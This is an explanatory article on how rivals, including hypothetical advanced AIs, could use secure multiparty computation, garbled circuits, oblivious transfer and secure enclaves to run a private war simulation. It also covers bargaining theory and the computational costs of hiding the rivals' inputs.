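# Secure multiparty computation and trusted hardware for running a conflict simulation privately

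## Why rivals would want to predict a conflict without showing their secrets

Private conflict simulation could let two rivals predict how a fight between them would end without showing each other their secrets. Each side enters what it knows about its own forces, technology, plans and weak points into a shared computation. The information it enters and wants to keep hidden is called its private input. The computation returns only the verdict, a prediction such as who would win or with what probability.

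Interest in the scheme comes mostly from people who study how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another, though the problem is older than AI and states face it too. The scheme relies on cryptographic methods for computing on data that nobody reveals, and on processors that shield a running program from the machine's owner. No published system appears to have applied either to a conflict. The closest working systems estimate the risk that two satellites will collide while their operators keep the orbits secret, or run a neural network on data that the network's owner never sees, so any claim about war is extrapolated from cases like these.

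### Why rational rivals fight

War harms both sides, so two sides that could foresee its result should be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon modeled this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States A and B dispute a territory of size 1. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p. Fighting also does damage worth a to A and b to B, so war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If neither side enjoys gambling, any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than fighting. Such splits always exist because a and b are positive.

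In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. But if each player is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. If both put their chances at 60 percent, each holds out for $40 and they can still settle. Above 70 percent, each holds out for more than half, and they can't reach a deal.

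Fearon argues that two rational players can both be so optimistic only if they know different things, because rational agents with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds. But private information alone cannot fully explain why they fail to reach a deal. Each side knows that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other side knows, and if they pooled their information, they would reach a common estimate and, with it, a deal. We therefore also need to explain what stops them from pooling it.

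Fearon argues that rivals withhold or misrepresent information because they are also bargaining. A state has reason to exaggerate its strength, because looking strong gets it better terms, and to conceal its plans, because it may fight worse if they become known. In Fearon's model, letting B announce how willing it is to fight, without giving anything up to do so, does not help. B would make whichever announcement drew the smallest demand from A, whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing from it.

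Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and a much better idea of how good its own army had become. Sharing this might have softened the Russian position. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances of winning.

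A private simulation mainly reduces exposure. It does much less to overcome disbelief, which is a separate obstacle, because hiding an input does not make it true. It also does not address some other causes of war. Fearon gives equal weight to commitment problems, where both sides can see a good deal but one of them would have reason to break it later. Two states that agree on p may also still fight because A has misjudged b. A verdict that gave only the odds of victory would not correct that mistake. A fuller verdict could include the predicted destruction, but b also reflects how much B cares about the territory, which no battle simulation can determine.

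### Letting a simulated war decide

The proposal to replace a war with a prediction of it came up early on in an online forum discussion about whether advanced AIs would fight one another. One commenter suggested that two AIs on the brink of war could agree on a procedure for predicting the outcome, such as a simulated war, and commit beforehand to accept the result. In Fearon's model, both sides always prefer war to be replaced by a split that gives one side a share of the prize equal to p, its probability of winning. An accurate prediction of p therefore also gives them a workable settlement. If the AIs instead run the simulated war once and give the whole prize to the simulated winner, each gets the same on average as from the split at p, and both avoid the losses of fighting.

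Another participant doubted that it would be so easy. If two agents know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain, they may also prefer fighting to committing to exchange information. The reply was a procedure for checking secrets, in which one AI claims a hidden advantage and the other promises it a larger share if the check confirms the claim. A third objection was that the claim itself reveals information, since a rival that knows an advantage exists can start looking for it. Nobody in the exchange explained how the check would work without one AI handing its secrets to the other, or to an arbiter that both would have to trust with all their secrets.

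A later version, "simulated conflict", appears in the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. Agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. The group classes this as a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

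It is still unclear whether self-interested agents would sign up. An agent that expects failed talks to end in a harmless simulation may push for more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Its rival can foresee this and will join only if joining does not invite higher demands. The group has conditions under which agents would agree, but they depend on assumptions it still wants to test. One is that agents can verify how the other side would have behaved under different commitments.

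### The army with a weak point

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) considered private information in conflicts between AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. They distinguish an agent's information about its chance of winning, which the other side needs in order to settle, from its information about secret technology, which the agent cannot safely reveal. They note that it may be difficult to disclose the chance of winning without also disclosing the technology.

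Two of the same researchers had already built a model with this structure in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), adapting its main example from earlier work by Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. A correct guess helps country 1 and hurts country 2, but a wrong guess hurts country 1 more than a correct one helps it, so country 1 does not attack without knowing where the weak point is.

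In a made-up example, two countries dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 believes there is a one in four chance that the army is strong. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and would refuse anything less, so the safe offer is 0.6, which leaves country 1 with 0.4. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.2, it has a three in four chance of keeping 0.8 and a one in four chance of a war worth 0.2 to it, an average of 0.65. It therefore makes the low offer. If the army is strong, they fight, although both would have done better if country 2 had taken 0.7 and country 1 had kept 0.3.

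Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, but they would also see the army's weak point. Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by guessing where to attack. After an inspection it knows where the weak point is, so it attacks. Avoiding war saves the two countries a total of 0.2. Even if country 1 gave up the entire saving, country 2 would get 0.8 from the settlement and lose 0.3 to the attack, leaving it with 0.5, which is less than it would get from war. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, country 2 does even worse, because country 1 makes the only offer and has no reason to give up any of the saving.

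A strong army has a good reason to stay silent about its strength if proving it would also reveal a weak point. This is an exception to much of the theory of disclosure, which holds that under many conditions everyone who can prove what they have will do so, because observers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

The example would be solved if country 2 could prove its strength and reveal nothing else, because its weak point has no bearing on who wins the war. Real conflicts are probably harder, because a gap in a country's defences would usually affect who wins, and an honest estimate of the country's chances would have to take the gap into account. Selective disclosure is then not enough, and the rivals need a way to use the secret in the estimate without revealing it.

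### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each player submits a device, a rule that sets how the player will act and to whom it will reveal its secrets, depending on the devices the others submit. Country 2 could submit a device that commits it to reveal everything to country 1 if country 1's device commits country 1 to a stated split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, country 2 would reveal nothing and punish country 1.

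They prove a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Suppose the players could jointly bring about some outcome, and each expects at least as much from it as it could get by breaking ranks while the others kept their secrets and did their worst to it. Then there are devices that make this outcome an equilibrium, so no player gains by submitting a different device. Such outcomes include ones without waste, among them settlements that replace the war. With the numbers above, a strong country 2 could show everything to country 1 if country 1 were bound to concede 0.7 and not to launch the sneak attack. Each country would then be 0.1 better off than in the war.

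The theorem makes the strong assumption that disclosures are true. A player may withhold its type (its strength and the location of its weak point, in the example) but cannot misstate it. Without that assumption, the only possible outcomes are those in which nobody would gain by lying, and in some bargaining problems every such outcome involves waste. The players must also be able to read and trust one another's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have such abilities today, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

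A further problem, and a more important one here, is that country 1 learns where the weak point is when the devices match, and only its commitment restrains it. If the commitment turns out to have a loophole, country 2 cannot take the secret back. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs while learning only its output. It would remove this exposure, because country 2 could enter the weak point into the calculation without revealing it to country 1.

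DiGiovanni and Clifton come close to this. They imagine AI agents that place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside. The copies report what the devices have decided, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device refused to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention MPC applied to machine learning as a possible way to build something like this box, but they do not develop the idea.

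Another option is to let the rival see the secret and then make it forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) starts from a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it but has no need to pay after seeing it. In one example, a spy in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. A human buyer cannot unlearn the names, but an AI agent running on suitable hardware could read them, decide whether to buy and, if it declined, provably delete what it had read. Country 2 could similarly let an AI agent inspect its forces, report that the army is strong and delete what it learned about the weak point. This works only if the hardware prevents the agent from keeping a hidden copy.

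### The ideal functionality

Cryptographers define the security of such a system by comparing it with an imaginary trusted agent, called the ideal functionality. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) gives the standard picture. In the ideal world, each party sends its input to the agent, who computes the agreed function, returns the output and reveals nothing else. In the real world, the parties instead exchange messages under a protocol, which is secure if taking part in it is as safe as dealing with the agent. For two rivals, the ideal functionality takes in both sets of war plans, runs the simulation and returns the result.

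Even the ideal agent cannot stop the parties from drawing conclusions from the verdict. *Secure Two-party Computation and Communication* (Kolesnikov, 2006) allows for this in its definition, which requires that the parties reveal nothing about their inputs except what the value of the function implies. The security of the protocol therefore does not limit how much a verdict about a war implies about those inputs.

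The classic example comes from *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), in which the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Suppose Alice has i millions and Bob has j, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10. One of Yao's solutions works as follows.

1. Bob picks a large random number x and encrypts it with Alice's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but only Alice can reverse. He calls the result k and sends Alice the number k − j + 1.
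2. Alice decrypts that number and the nine that follow it. The j-th of her ten results is x, but she does not know j and all ten look random to her.
3. She divides all ten by a random prime number and keeps the remainders, choosing a prime that leaves them well apart. She then adds 1 to every remainder after the i-th and sends Bob the prime and the list.
4. Bob looks only at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of x, Alice did not add 1 there, so i is at least j. If it does not match, Bob is richer. He tells Alice which.

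Alice has received one random-looking number and the answer. Bob has a list but can check only one entry, because he does not know what the others were before Alice changed some of them. If the inputs are military strength instead of wealth, the protocol crudely predicts the winner of a war, assuming the stronger side always wins.

Yao also proved that the approach extends well beyond comparing two numbers. One of his applications, "oblivious negotiation", resembles a private conflict simulation. Alice wants to sell Bob a house, and each has a bargaining strategy. Together, the two strategies determine either a price or no deal. A secure protocol can compute that result while each side learns nothing about the other's strategy except that it is consistent with the result.

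### Who might cheat, and how

How hard it is to match the ideal functionality depends on how the parties may misbehave. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages. In the millionaires' protocol, a semi-honest Bob would try to work out what another entry in Alice's list was before she changed it. He fails only because this would take far too much computation. A malicious adversary may do anything. A malicious Bob could lie to Alice in the last step about who is richer.

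Yao showed that protocols can make the chance of successful cheating as small as the parties like, without either party having to reveal its private information afterwards. The one exception he noted is that no protocol can stop Alice from behaving throughout as if she had a different fortune. This false-input problem is why DiGiovanni and Clifton had to assume verified types.

Rivals on the edge of war do not fit the semi-honest model, because they may gain a lot by cheating. Kong and colleagues, writing about trade in information, treat all parties as strategic, meaning that they cheat when it benefits them. That also seems right for two hostile AIs, so a cautious designer would plan for malicious behaviour from the start.

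The number of corrupt parties also matters. Cryptographers call it an honest majority when fewer than half of the computing parties are corrupt, and a dishonest majority when as many as all but one may be. Two rivals computing alone always face a dishonest majority, because each must assume the other is corrupt, and one of two is already half. To get an honest majority, they would have to bring in outsiders to share the computation and agree on ones who will not collude with either side.

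Three technologies could replace the trusted agent. With MPC, the rivals run the simulation just by exchanging messages, typically by splitting each secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, or by having one party encrypt the whole computation for the other to run without seeing the secrets. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work directly on encrypted inputs and produce an encrypted result, which the rivals then decrypt together. A secure enclave is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware shields from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside, so that each rival can check the simulation before sending it any secrets.

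## Turning a conflict model into a computation that hides its inputs

The steps an ordinary program takes depend on its data, so anyone who watches it run can learn about the data even if every number is encrypted. MPC and homomorphic encryption avoid this by running circuits. A circuit is a fixed list of additions and multiplications, or of logic gates, that runs in the same order whatever the secrets are. A very simple model of war needs only a very small circuit, but almost every realistic detail added to the model makes the circuit bigger.

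### A war that comes down to one comparison

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently described battles with equations for how fast each side loses units. Let A and B be the numbers of units that the two sides still have. Each of A's units destroys α of B's units per unit of time, and each of B's units destroys β of A's, so

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, find the winner without solving these equations. They look at the quantity αA² − βB², whose rate of change is

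2αA × (−βB) − 2βB × (−αA) = 0.

The quantity therefore keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, A cannot run out of units, because with A at zero the quantity would be −βB², which is never positive. So A wins if αA² is greater than βB² at the start, and B wins if it is smaller. This is Lanchester's square law, and αA² and βB² are the two sides' strength scores. Numbers count for more than quality because the scores square them. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of an army with twice as many units beating an enemy whose units are three times as effective.

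Suppose A has 1,000 units with an effectiveness of 0.010, and B has 800 units with an effectiveness of 0.017. A's strength score is 0.010 × 1,000², or 10,000. B's is 0.017 × 800², or 10,880, so B wins. When A's last unit falls, B's score has dropped to the difference, 880, and B has √(880/0.017), or about 228, units left.

If α depends only on A's own data and β only on B's, each side can compute its strength score on its own. The two sides then only need to find out which score is larger without revealing either, which is Yao's millionaires' problem. This also holds if each side has several kinds of unit, because MacKay shows that a mixed force fights like a uniform one with the same number of units and the same average effectiveness.

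However, this model is not reliable enough to decide a territorial dispute. MacKay reports that it does not fit real battles very well. When researchers fitted a more flexible version to past battles, the best-fitting exponents varied so much that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting a particular battle. Modern war simulations include chance, many kinds of unit and many assumptions.

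### Multiplying one side's secrets by the other's

The single comparison is no longer enough when A's effectiveness depends on B's defences. Suppose that, without those defences, one A unit's guns would destroy 0.008 of B's units per unit of time and its missiles 0.020. B's armour lets through three quarters of the gunfire, and its interceptors let through a fifth of the missiles. A's real effectiveness is then 0.008 × 0.75 + 0.020 × 0.2, which gives the 0.010 used above. A can't calculate this by itself, because it would need to know how good B's defences are.

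If B's interceptors had a gap that let through half the missiles, A's effectiveness would be 0.016 and its strength score 16,000, and A would win. B would want to hide this gap, so the parties need to multiply A's secret firepower by B's secret interception rate without either seeing the other's number.

Such products are the main source of delay in many protocols, including those based on secret sharing, the MPC method that splits each secret into pieces. Krips and Willemson, in *Hybrid Model of Fixed and Floating Point Numbers in Secure Multiparty Computations*, use a form of it in which the parties can add two shared values without exchanging messages but must communicate to multiply them. Communication takes up most of the time in most such computations. If A has 50 kinds of weapon, B has 50 kinds of target and every pairing has its own secret hit rate and protection, the parties need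 2,500 products just to fill in the table.

Most realistic models also have no formula like the square law, so the parties must simulate the battle one step at a time. MacKay gives a version of Lanchester's model that does this. In each step, A loses β times B's current number and B loses α times A's. Each step multiplies the difference between the strength scores by 1 − αβ, so the difference shrinks slightly but never changes sign. In the example, A runs out of units after about 148 steps, and B's lead falls from 880 to about 858. The winner is the same as under the square law, but the parties need about 148 rounds of secret multiplication instead of one comparison.

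The most similar published computation may be in epidemiology. *Private Agent-Based Modeling* (2024) applies MPC to simulations that track many individuals separately. In a simulated epidemic, each person would receive the correct probability of infection without anyone learning who was ill.

### Branches and running time

A computation is data-oblivious, or just oblivious, if watching it run reveals nothing about the secret data. According to *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on neural networks in secure enclaves, secret data must not determine which branch the program takes, how many times a loop repeats or which memory location the program reads.

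Suppose a fleet retreats once it has lost half of its ships. An ordinary program checks the losses and then runs either the code for retreating or the code for fighting on. An oblivious one runs both. If c is a secret bit that equals 1 when the fleet should retreat, and x and y are the results of retreating and of fighting on, the program continues with

y + c(x − y),

which equals x if c is 1 and y if c is 0. Nobody sees which result went forward. The waste stays manageable if the program merges the results after every decision. Ten retreat-or-fight decisions in a row have 1,024 possible histories, but with a merge after each one the parties compute only 20 branches.

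Cryptographers have reduced part of this overhead. When one party encrypts the whole computation for the other to run, the slowest part is usually sending the encrypted version, known as a garbled circuit. Heath and Kolesnikov's *Stacked Garbling* shows that the sender can instead combine the encrypted branches into a single string as long as the longest of them. The receiver does not know which branch the computation takes, so she tries each in turn, regenerating the others from short seeds and removing them from the string. The circuit then discards the meaningless results from the wrong guesses.

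With 16 branches, this cut the data sent by a factor of 10.5 and made the whole computation more than four times faster over a slow network. But the parties still had to process every branch, and the work grew with the square of the number of branches, b. *LogStack* (Heath and Kolesnikov, 2021) reduced this growth from b² to b log b. For 16 branches, that is a drop from 256 to 64, ignoring constant factors.

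Loops leak in a similar way. The example battle ends after about 148 steps, but it would end after about 40 if A had only 500 units. If the simulation stopped when one side ran out of units, B could count the steps and, knowing its own forces, learn a good deal about A's. The parties must therefore agree on a number of steps in advance and always run all of them. Once a side has no units left, the remaining steps are dummies that multiply all losses by zero.

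Slavík and Švígler note that when the two strength scores are equal, both armies shrink towards zero forever, so no step limit is long enough for every battle. At the example's rates of fire, a limit of 1,000 steps would settle everything but near-perfect ties, but it would take almost seven times as much computation as the 148 steps the example battle needs. If both sides' rates were a tenth as high, the same battle would last about 1,480 steps, and the simulation would stop before it ended. The parties have to base the limit on what they are willing to say publicly about the slowest war they might fight.

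### Looking things up in secret

A simulation with a map has to look up the terrain around each unit. If it reads the entry for the sea around A's submarine whenever the submarine moves, anyone who can see which memory locations it reads learns where the submarine is, even if they can't read the entry.

*O2N2* (2026), a paper on searching data privately, defines the goal precisely. Let Access(x) be the pattern of memory locations that a program touches when it runs on input x. The program is oblivious if, for any two inputs x and x′,

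Δ(Access(x), Access(x′)) ≤ negl(λ).

Here Δ measures how far apart the two patterns' probability distributions are, and λ is the security parameter, a number the designer can raise for more protection. The right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as λ grows, so in practice someone watching the memory can't tell one input from another.

The simplest way to hide which map cell a program looks up is to read the whole map every time and secretly keep one entry. For a map with a million cells, each lookup takes a million reads. Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced a better method, oblivious RAM, which turns each lookup into a series of reads and writes that looks the same whichever entry the program fetches. Many versions store the data in a tree and assign each entry to a random branch. To fetch an entry, the program reads everything along its branch and then assigns the entry to a new random branch,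 so a second lookup of the same cell reads a branch unrelated to the first.

In the constructions *O2N2* describes, the overhead per lookup grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the memory's size. For a million cells, that square is about 400, before constant factors that can be large. Oblivious RAM still reveals how many operations the program performed, as *Data Structures for Private Token Transfers in TEE-Based Networks* (2026) points out, so the program still needs to run for a fixed number of steps.

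Some simulations can do without lookups. If every unit might fire at every enemy unit, the parties can compute all the pairs in a fixed order and multiply the result by zero where two units are out of range. With 1,000 units against 800, there are 800,000 pairs per step, or 800 million over 1,000 steps. Oblivious RAM becomes worthwhile when most of those pairs would be out of range.

### Fractions and rounding

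Ordinary simulations use floating-point numbers, in which the decimal point moves to suit the size of the number. Krips and Willemson explain that adding two of them in secret is slow because the parties must first line up the points without learning where they are. Fixed-point numbers avoid this step. With m binary digits after the point, the parties store a fraction as a whole number x that stands for x/2^m, so they can add two secret fractions as easily as two whole numbers.

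Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of digits after the point, so the parties drop the last m. Each party can drop them from its own share without sending any messages, but the result may then be slightly too small. With two parties, the error is at most 1/2^m.

Using too few binary digits can change who wins. With 16 binary digits after the point, the example's effectiveness rates of 0.010 for A and 0.017 for B give strength scores of about 9,995 and 10,879, so B still wins. With 8, the rates round to 3/256 and 4/256. A's score becomes about 11,719 and B's becomes 10,000, so A wins.

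Numbers can also become too large for their format. A 32-bit number with 16 bits after the point can't reach 65,536, so squaring A's 1,000 units gives 16,960 instead of a million. Krips and Willemson do not check for this, because a check would leak information about the secrets or slow the computation too much. They leave the user to choose inputs that avoid overflow. Two rivals cannot inspect each other's inputs, so they would have to prove beforehand that no permitted input could cause an overflow, or accept the slowdown of a hidden check. In this case they could avoid the problem by multiplying 1,000 by 0.010 before multiplying by 1,000 again.

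More complicated functions need further approximations, such as an exponential that makes accuracy fall with distance or a bell curve that turns an aiming error into a chance of hitting. Kerik, Laud and Randmets, in *Optimizing MPC for robust and scalable integer and floating-point arithmetic*, replace such functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. For the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve, they use different polynomials for different ranges. They compute all of them and secretly select the right one, but calculate the powers of the input only once to save work. Their system ran tens of millions of integer operations per second, but only hundreds of thousands of floating-point operations. It used three computing parties and assumed that at most one was corrupt and that even that one followed the protocol. Two hostile rivals could not use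 the system as it stands, but the difference in speed gives them a strong reason to stay with fixed-point numbers where they can.

### Dice that neither side controls

Many war simulations are Monte Carlo models, which run the same war many times with different random events and count how often each side wins. If A controlled the random numbers, it could make its own missiles hit. Seeing them in advance would also help, because A could pick a plan that happened to win with those numbers. The danger is greatest if the rivals have agreed to simulate the war once and give the winner the whole prize.

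Two parties can make fair random numbers by each supplying secret random bits. If A enters 1011 and B enters 0110, the circuit combines them into 1101, with a 1 wherever the two inputs differ. If B chose its bits at random, every combined result is equally likely, whatever A entered. A must not see B's bits before choosing its own. Security against malicious adversaries ensures this, because in the ideal functionality both parties hand over their inputs before either learns anything.

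The parties must keep the combined random bits secret too, or each could use them to replay the war and work out more than the verdict. To decide whether a missile with a secret hit rate of 0.3 hits its target, the circuit treats some of these bits as a fraction between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is below 0.3. Each random event therefore needs at least one secret comparison.

The computation and randomness required grow in proportion to the number of runs. When the sides are evenly matched, 100 runs typically give an estimate about 5 percentage points from the true chance of winning, and 10,000 runs reduce that error to about half a point. At 1,000 steps per run and one 32-bit random number per step, 10,000 runs need 40 megabytes of random data from each side, which is easy to supply. The main burden is computing the 10 million steps, although the parties can carry out separate runs at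 the same time.

### Plans as private programs

So far each side's private input has been a list of numbers, but a war also depends on what the sides decide to do. MacKay shows how much a weaker army gains if it can split a stronger one and fight the parts separately. In the running example, suppose A fights B's 800 units in two groups of 400. Each group has a strength score of 2,720, so A still has 4,560 of its 10,000 points after beating both. A wins with about 675 units left, although it would have lost to the same 800 units together.

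It is more practical for each side to supply a plan than for the simulation to work out the best plans itself, which would be hard even without secrecy. Slavík and Švígler study a commander who must divide a force among several separate battlefields and already knows where the enemy is. They prove that finding the division that destroys the most enemy units is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

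A good plan reacts to events, which makes it a program, and each side wants to run its program without revealing it. Cryptographers call this private function evaluation. Katz and Malka define it in *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* for two parties, one with a secret input and the other with a secret function, which might be classified. The parties learn only the result, the lengths of the input and output, and a limit on the size of the function.

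The standard method uses a universal circuit, a public circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. It contains programmable gates, which can act as any two-input gate, and switches that route each value to the gate that uses it. The settings of these gates and switches describe the secret program, so the program's owner enters them as a private input. The parties then run the universal circuit with an ordinary secure protocol.

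Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to build universal circuits whose size grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the size of the circuit they imitate. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, reduced the number of AND gates, which dominate the cost in many protocols, to about 3n log n. They also proved that their approach can't go below 2.95n log n. The overheads they measured grow with the size of the program:

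| Program to hide | Size of its circuit | AND gates in the universal circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit numbers | 342 | 6,930 | 20 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers | 12,202 | 439,000 | 36 |
| AES encryption | 38,518 | 1.58 million | 41 |
| SHA-256 hash function | 201,206 | 9.65 million | 48 |

By rough extrapolation from these figures, a war plan no more complicated than a 32-bit multiplication would need 439,000 AND gates per decision. If each of the two sides makes one decision per step, 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps would need almost 9 trillion AND gates for the plans alone.

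Other methods avoid the logarithmic factor. In Katz and Malka's protocol, one party prepares a set of encrypted gates and the other connects them according to its secret program, without revealing the connections. The work grows only in proportion to the program's size, but the protocol relies on slow public-key encryption, and researchers long expected universal circuits to be faster in practice. Holz, Kiss and colleagues optimised the protocol and overturned that expectation in *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical* (2020). According to *TETRIS* (2024), their version sends less data than universal circuits for programs of any size and needs less computation for programs of more than a few thousand gates.

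Katz and Malka designed their main protocol for semi-honest parties, which is not enough for enemies. *PFE* (Jia and Li, 2022) addresses malicious parties while keeping complexity proportional to the program's size. *Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this linear scaling to any number of parties and to circuits made of additions and multiplications, which suit a numerical simulation better than logic gates.

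Hiding only part of the program takes less computation. Günther, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) built a framework for this, called semi-private function evaluation, in which the non-critical parts stay public. For AI agents, the program would naturally be a neural network that chooses each move. The agents publicly agree on the number and size of its layers, and each secretly enters its own weights. Every network of that shape performs the same operations in the same order, so the agents don't need a universal circuit. But they need a secret multiplication for nearly every weight at every decision, and an agent whose best strategy doesn't fit the agreed network would have to enter a worse one.

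Keeping programs secret, and not only numbers, creates another danger. Katz and Malka point out that privacy means nothing if a party can submit any function, since it could submit one that returns the other's input. They rely on the output being much shorter than the input. A one-bit verdict meets that condition, but A could still choose which bit it learns. It could submit a plan that surrenders if B's weak point is in the north and otherwise fights a war A is sure to win. The verdict would then reveal whether the weak point is there. To prevent this, the simulator should show each plan only what that side's forces could observe in a real war.

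### Which demands enclaves relax

Inside a secure enclave, an ordinary processor works on decrypted data at close to its normal speed. Multiplying two secrets takes no more work than multiplying any other numbers, and floating-point arithmetic works as usual. Each rival can send its plan as an ordinary encrypted program, so universal circuits are unnecessary. The processor can also supply random numbers, although rivals who distrust its manufacturer may still prefer to combine their own.

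Code running in an enclave still needs to be oblivious, because the enclave's owner can't read the data but may be able to watch how the program runs. *TENNOR* lists three ways in which memory access can reveal secrets: reads and writes inside the enclave, reads and writes to encrypted memory outside it, and competition for parts of the processor that several programs share. Early designs mostly protected the memory outside. Later ones aim for double obliviousness, which also hides the pattern of accesses inside the enclave.

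Rivals who want this protection must still fix the number of steps, process both sides of every secret branch and hide their lookups, although each extra operation takes far less computation than it would under MPC. They also need to limit how the submitted plans run. Otherwise, A could write a plan that takes longer whenever B's forces have a particular weakness, and anyone timing the enclave would learn of the weakness before the verdict.

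## Garbled circuits and secret sharing

Two rivals who trust neither an enclave nor an outsider can use Yao's garbled circuits or secret sharing. With garbled circuits, one rival encrypts the simulation and the other runs it. Secret sharing splits every number into pieces, and both rivals compute on the pieces. In their basic form, both methods protect only against a semi-honest rival, but researchers later added checks that catch a malicious one.

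### Encrypting a single gate

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) introduces garbled circuits through a lookup table. Suppose A writes out the verdict for every possible pair of strength scores, encrypts each entry with two keys, one for A's score and one for B's, and sends B the entries in shuffled order. If B then receives the keys for the two actual scores, it can decrypt only the entry containing their verdict. But for two 14-bit scores, the table would have 2^28 entries, or about 268 million. Yao's method therefore makes a separate table for each logic gate. A two-input gate needs only four rows, one for each combination of input bits.

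B must not learn the bits that pass between the gates either. For every wire in the circuit, A picks two random 128-bit strings, or labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Suppose an AND gate has input wires u and v and output wire w, with labels U0 and U1, V0 and V1, and W0 and W1. A prepares this table:

| u | v | u AND v | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | H(U0, V0) ⊕ W0 |
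| 0 | 1 | 0 | H(U0, V1) ⊕ W0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | H(U1, V0) ⊕ W0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | H(U1, V1) ⊕ W1 |

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings differ. H is a hash function whose result looks random to anyone who does not have both labels. XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so if B holds U1 and V0, it can compute H(U1, V0) and XOR it with the third row to recover W0, but it cannot decrypt the other three rows.

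A sends B only the last column, with the rows shuffled. A attaches an extra bit to every label so that B can find the right row. For each wire, A randomly chooses which of the two labels gets a 1 and which gets a 0, then sorts the rows by these bits. B ends up with W0, a random string, but can't tell which value it stands for. B uses it as a key for the next gate.

### Oblivious transfer

To start, B needs one label for every input wire. A simply sends the labels for its own input bits. B's input is harder, because A must not learn B's bits and B must not get both labels for any of them. Oblivious transfer is a protocol for this situation. A offers two strings and B receives the one it chooses, while A does not learn which one that was and B learns nothing about the other. Evans and colleagues give a simple version:

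1. B creates a public key with a matching secret key. It also picks a second public key at random, for which it has no secret key.
2. B sends A both public keys, with the real one first if its input bit is 0 and second if the bit is 1.
3. A encrypts the label for 0 with the first key and the label for 1 with the second, and sends B both results.
4. B decrypts the one it can.

A cannot tell the two public keys apart, so it does not learn B's bit. But in this version B could create two real key pairs and decrypt both labels. If B did this for all its input bits, it could rerun the circuit with any score in place of its own. It could compare A's score with 8,191, then with 4,095 or 12,287, and so on, and learn A's exact score after 14 runs. Rivals would need a more elaborate version that prevents this.

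Public-key encryption is slow, and a simulation may have millions of input bits. Ishai and colleagues solved this problem in 2003 with a method in which the parties carry out a fixed number of oblivious transfers with public-key encryption, typically 128, and use these to produce as many more as they need, with only two or three hash computations for each.

### A two-bit war

Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *How to Combine Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuits*, designed a small circuit for comparing two numbers. It starts with the lowest bits and keeps a running bit c, which is 1 if A's number is larger so far. At each position, with a as A's bit and b as B's, the circuit replaces c with

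a ⊕ ((a ⊕ c) AND (b ⊕ c)).

If a and b are equal, this leaves c unchanged. If they differ, it sets c to a, because whoever has a 1 in the higher position has the larger number. The running bit c starts at 0 and ends as 1 only if A's score is larger than B's.

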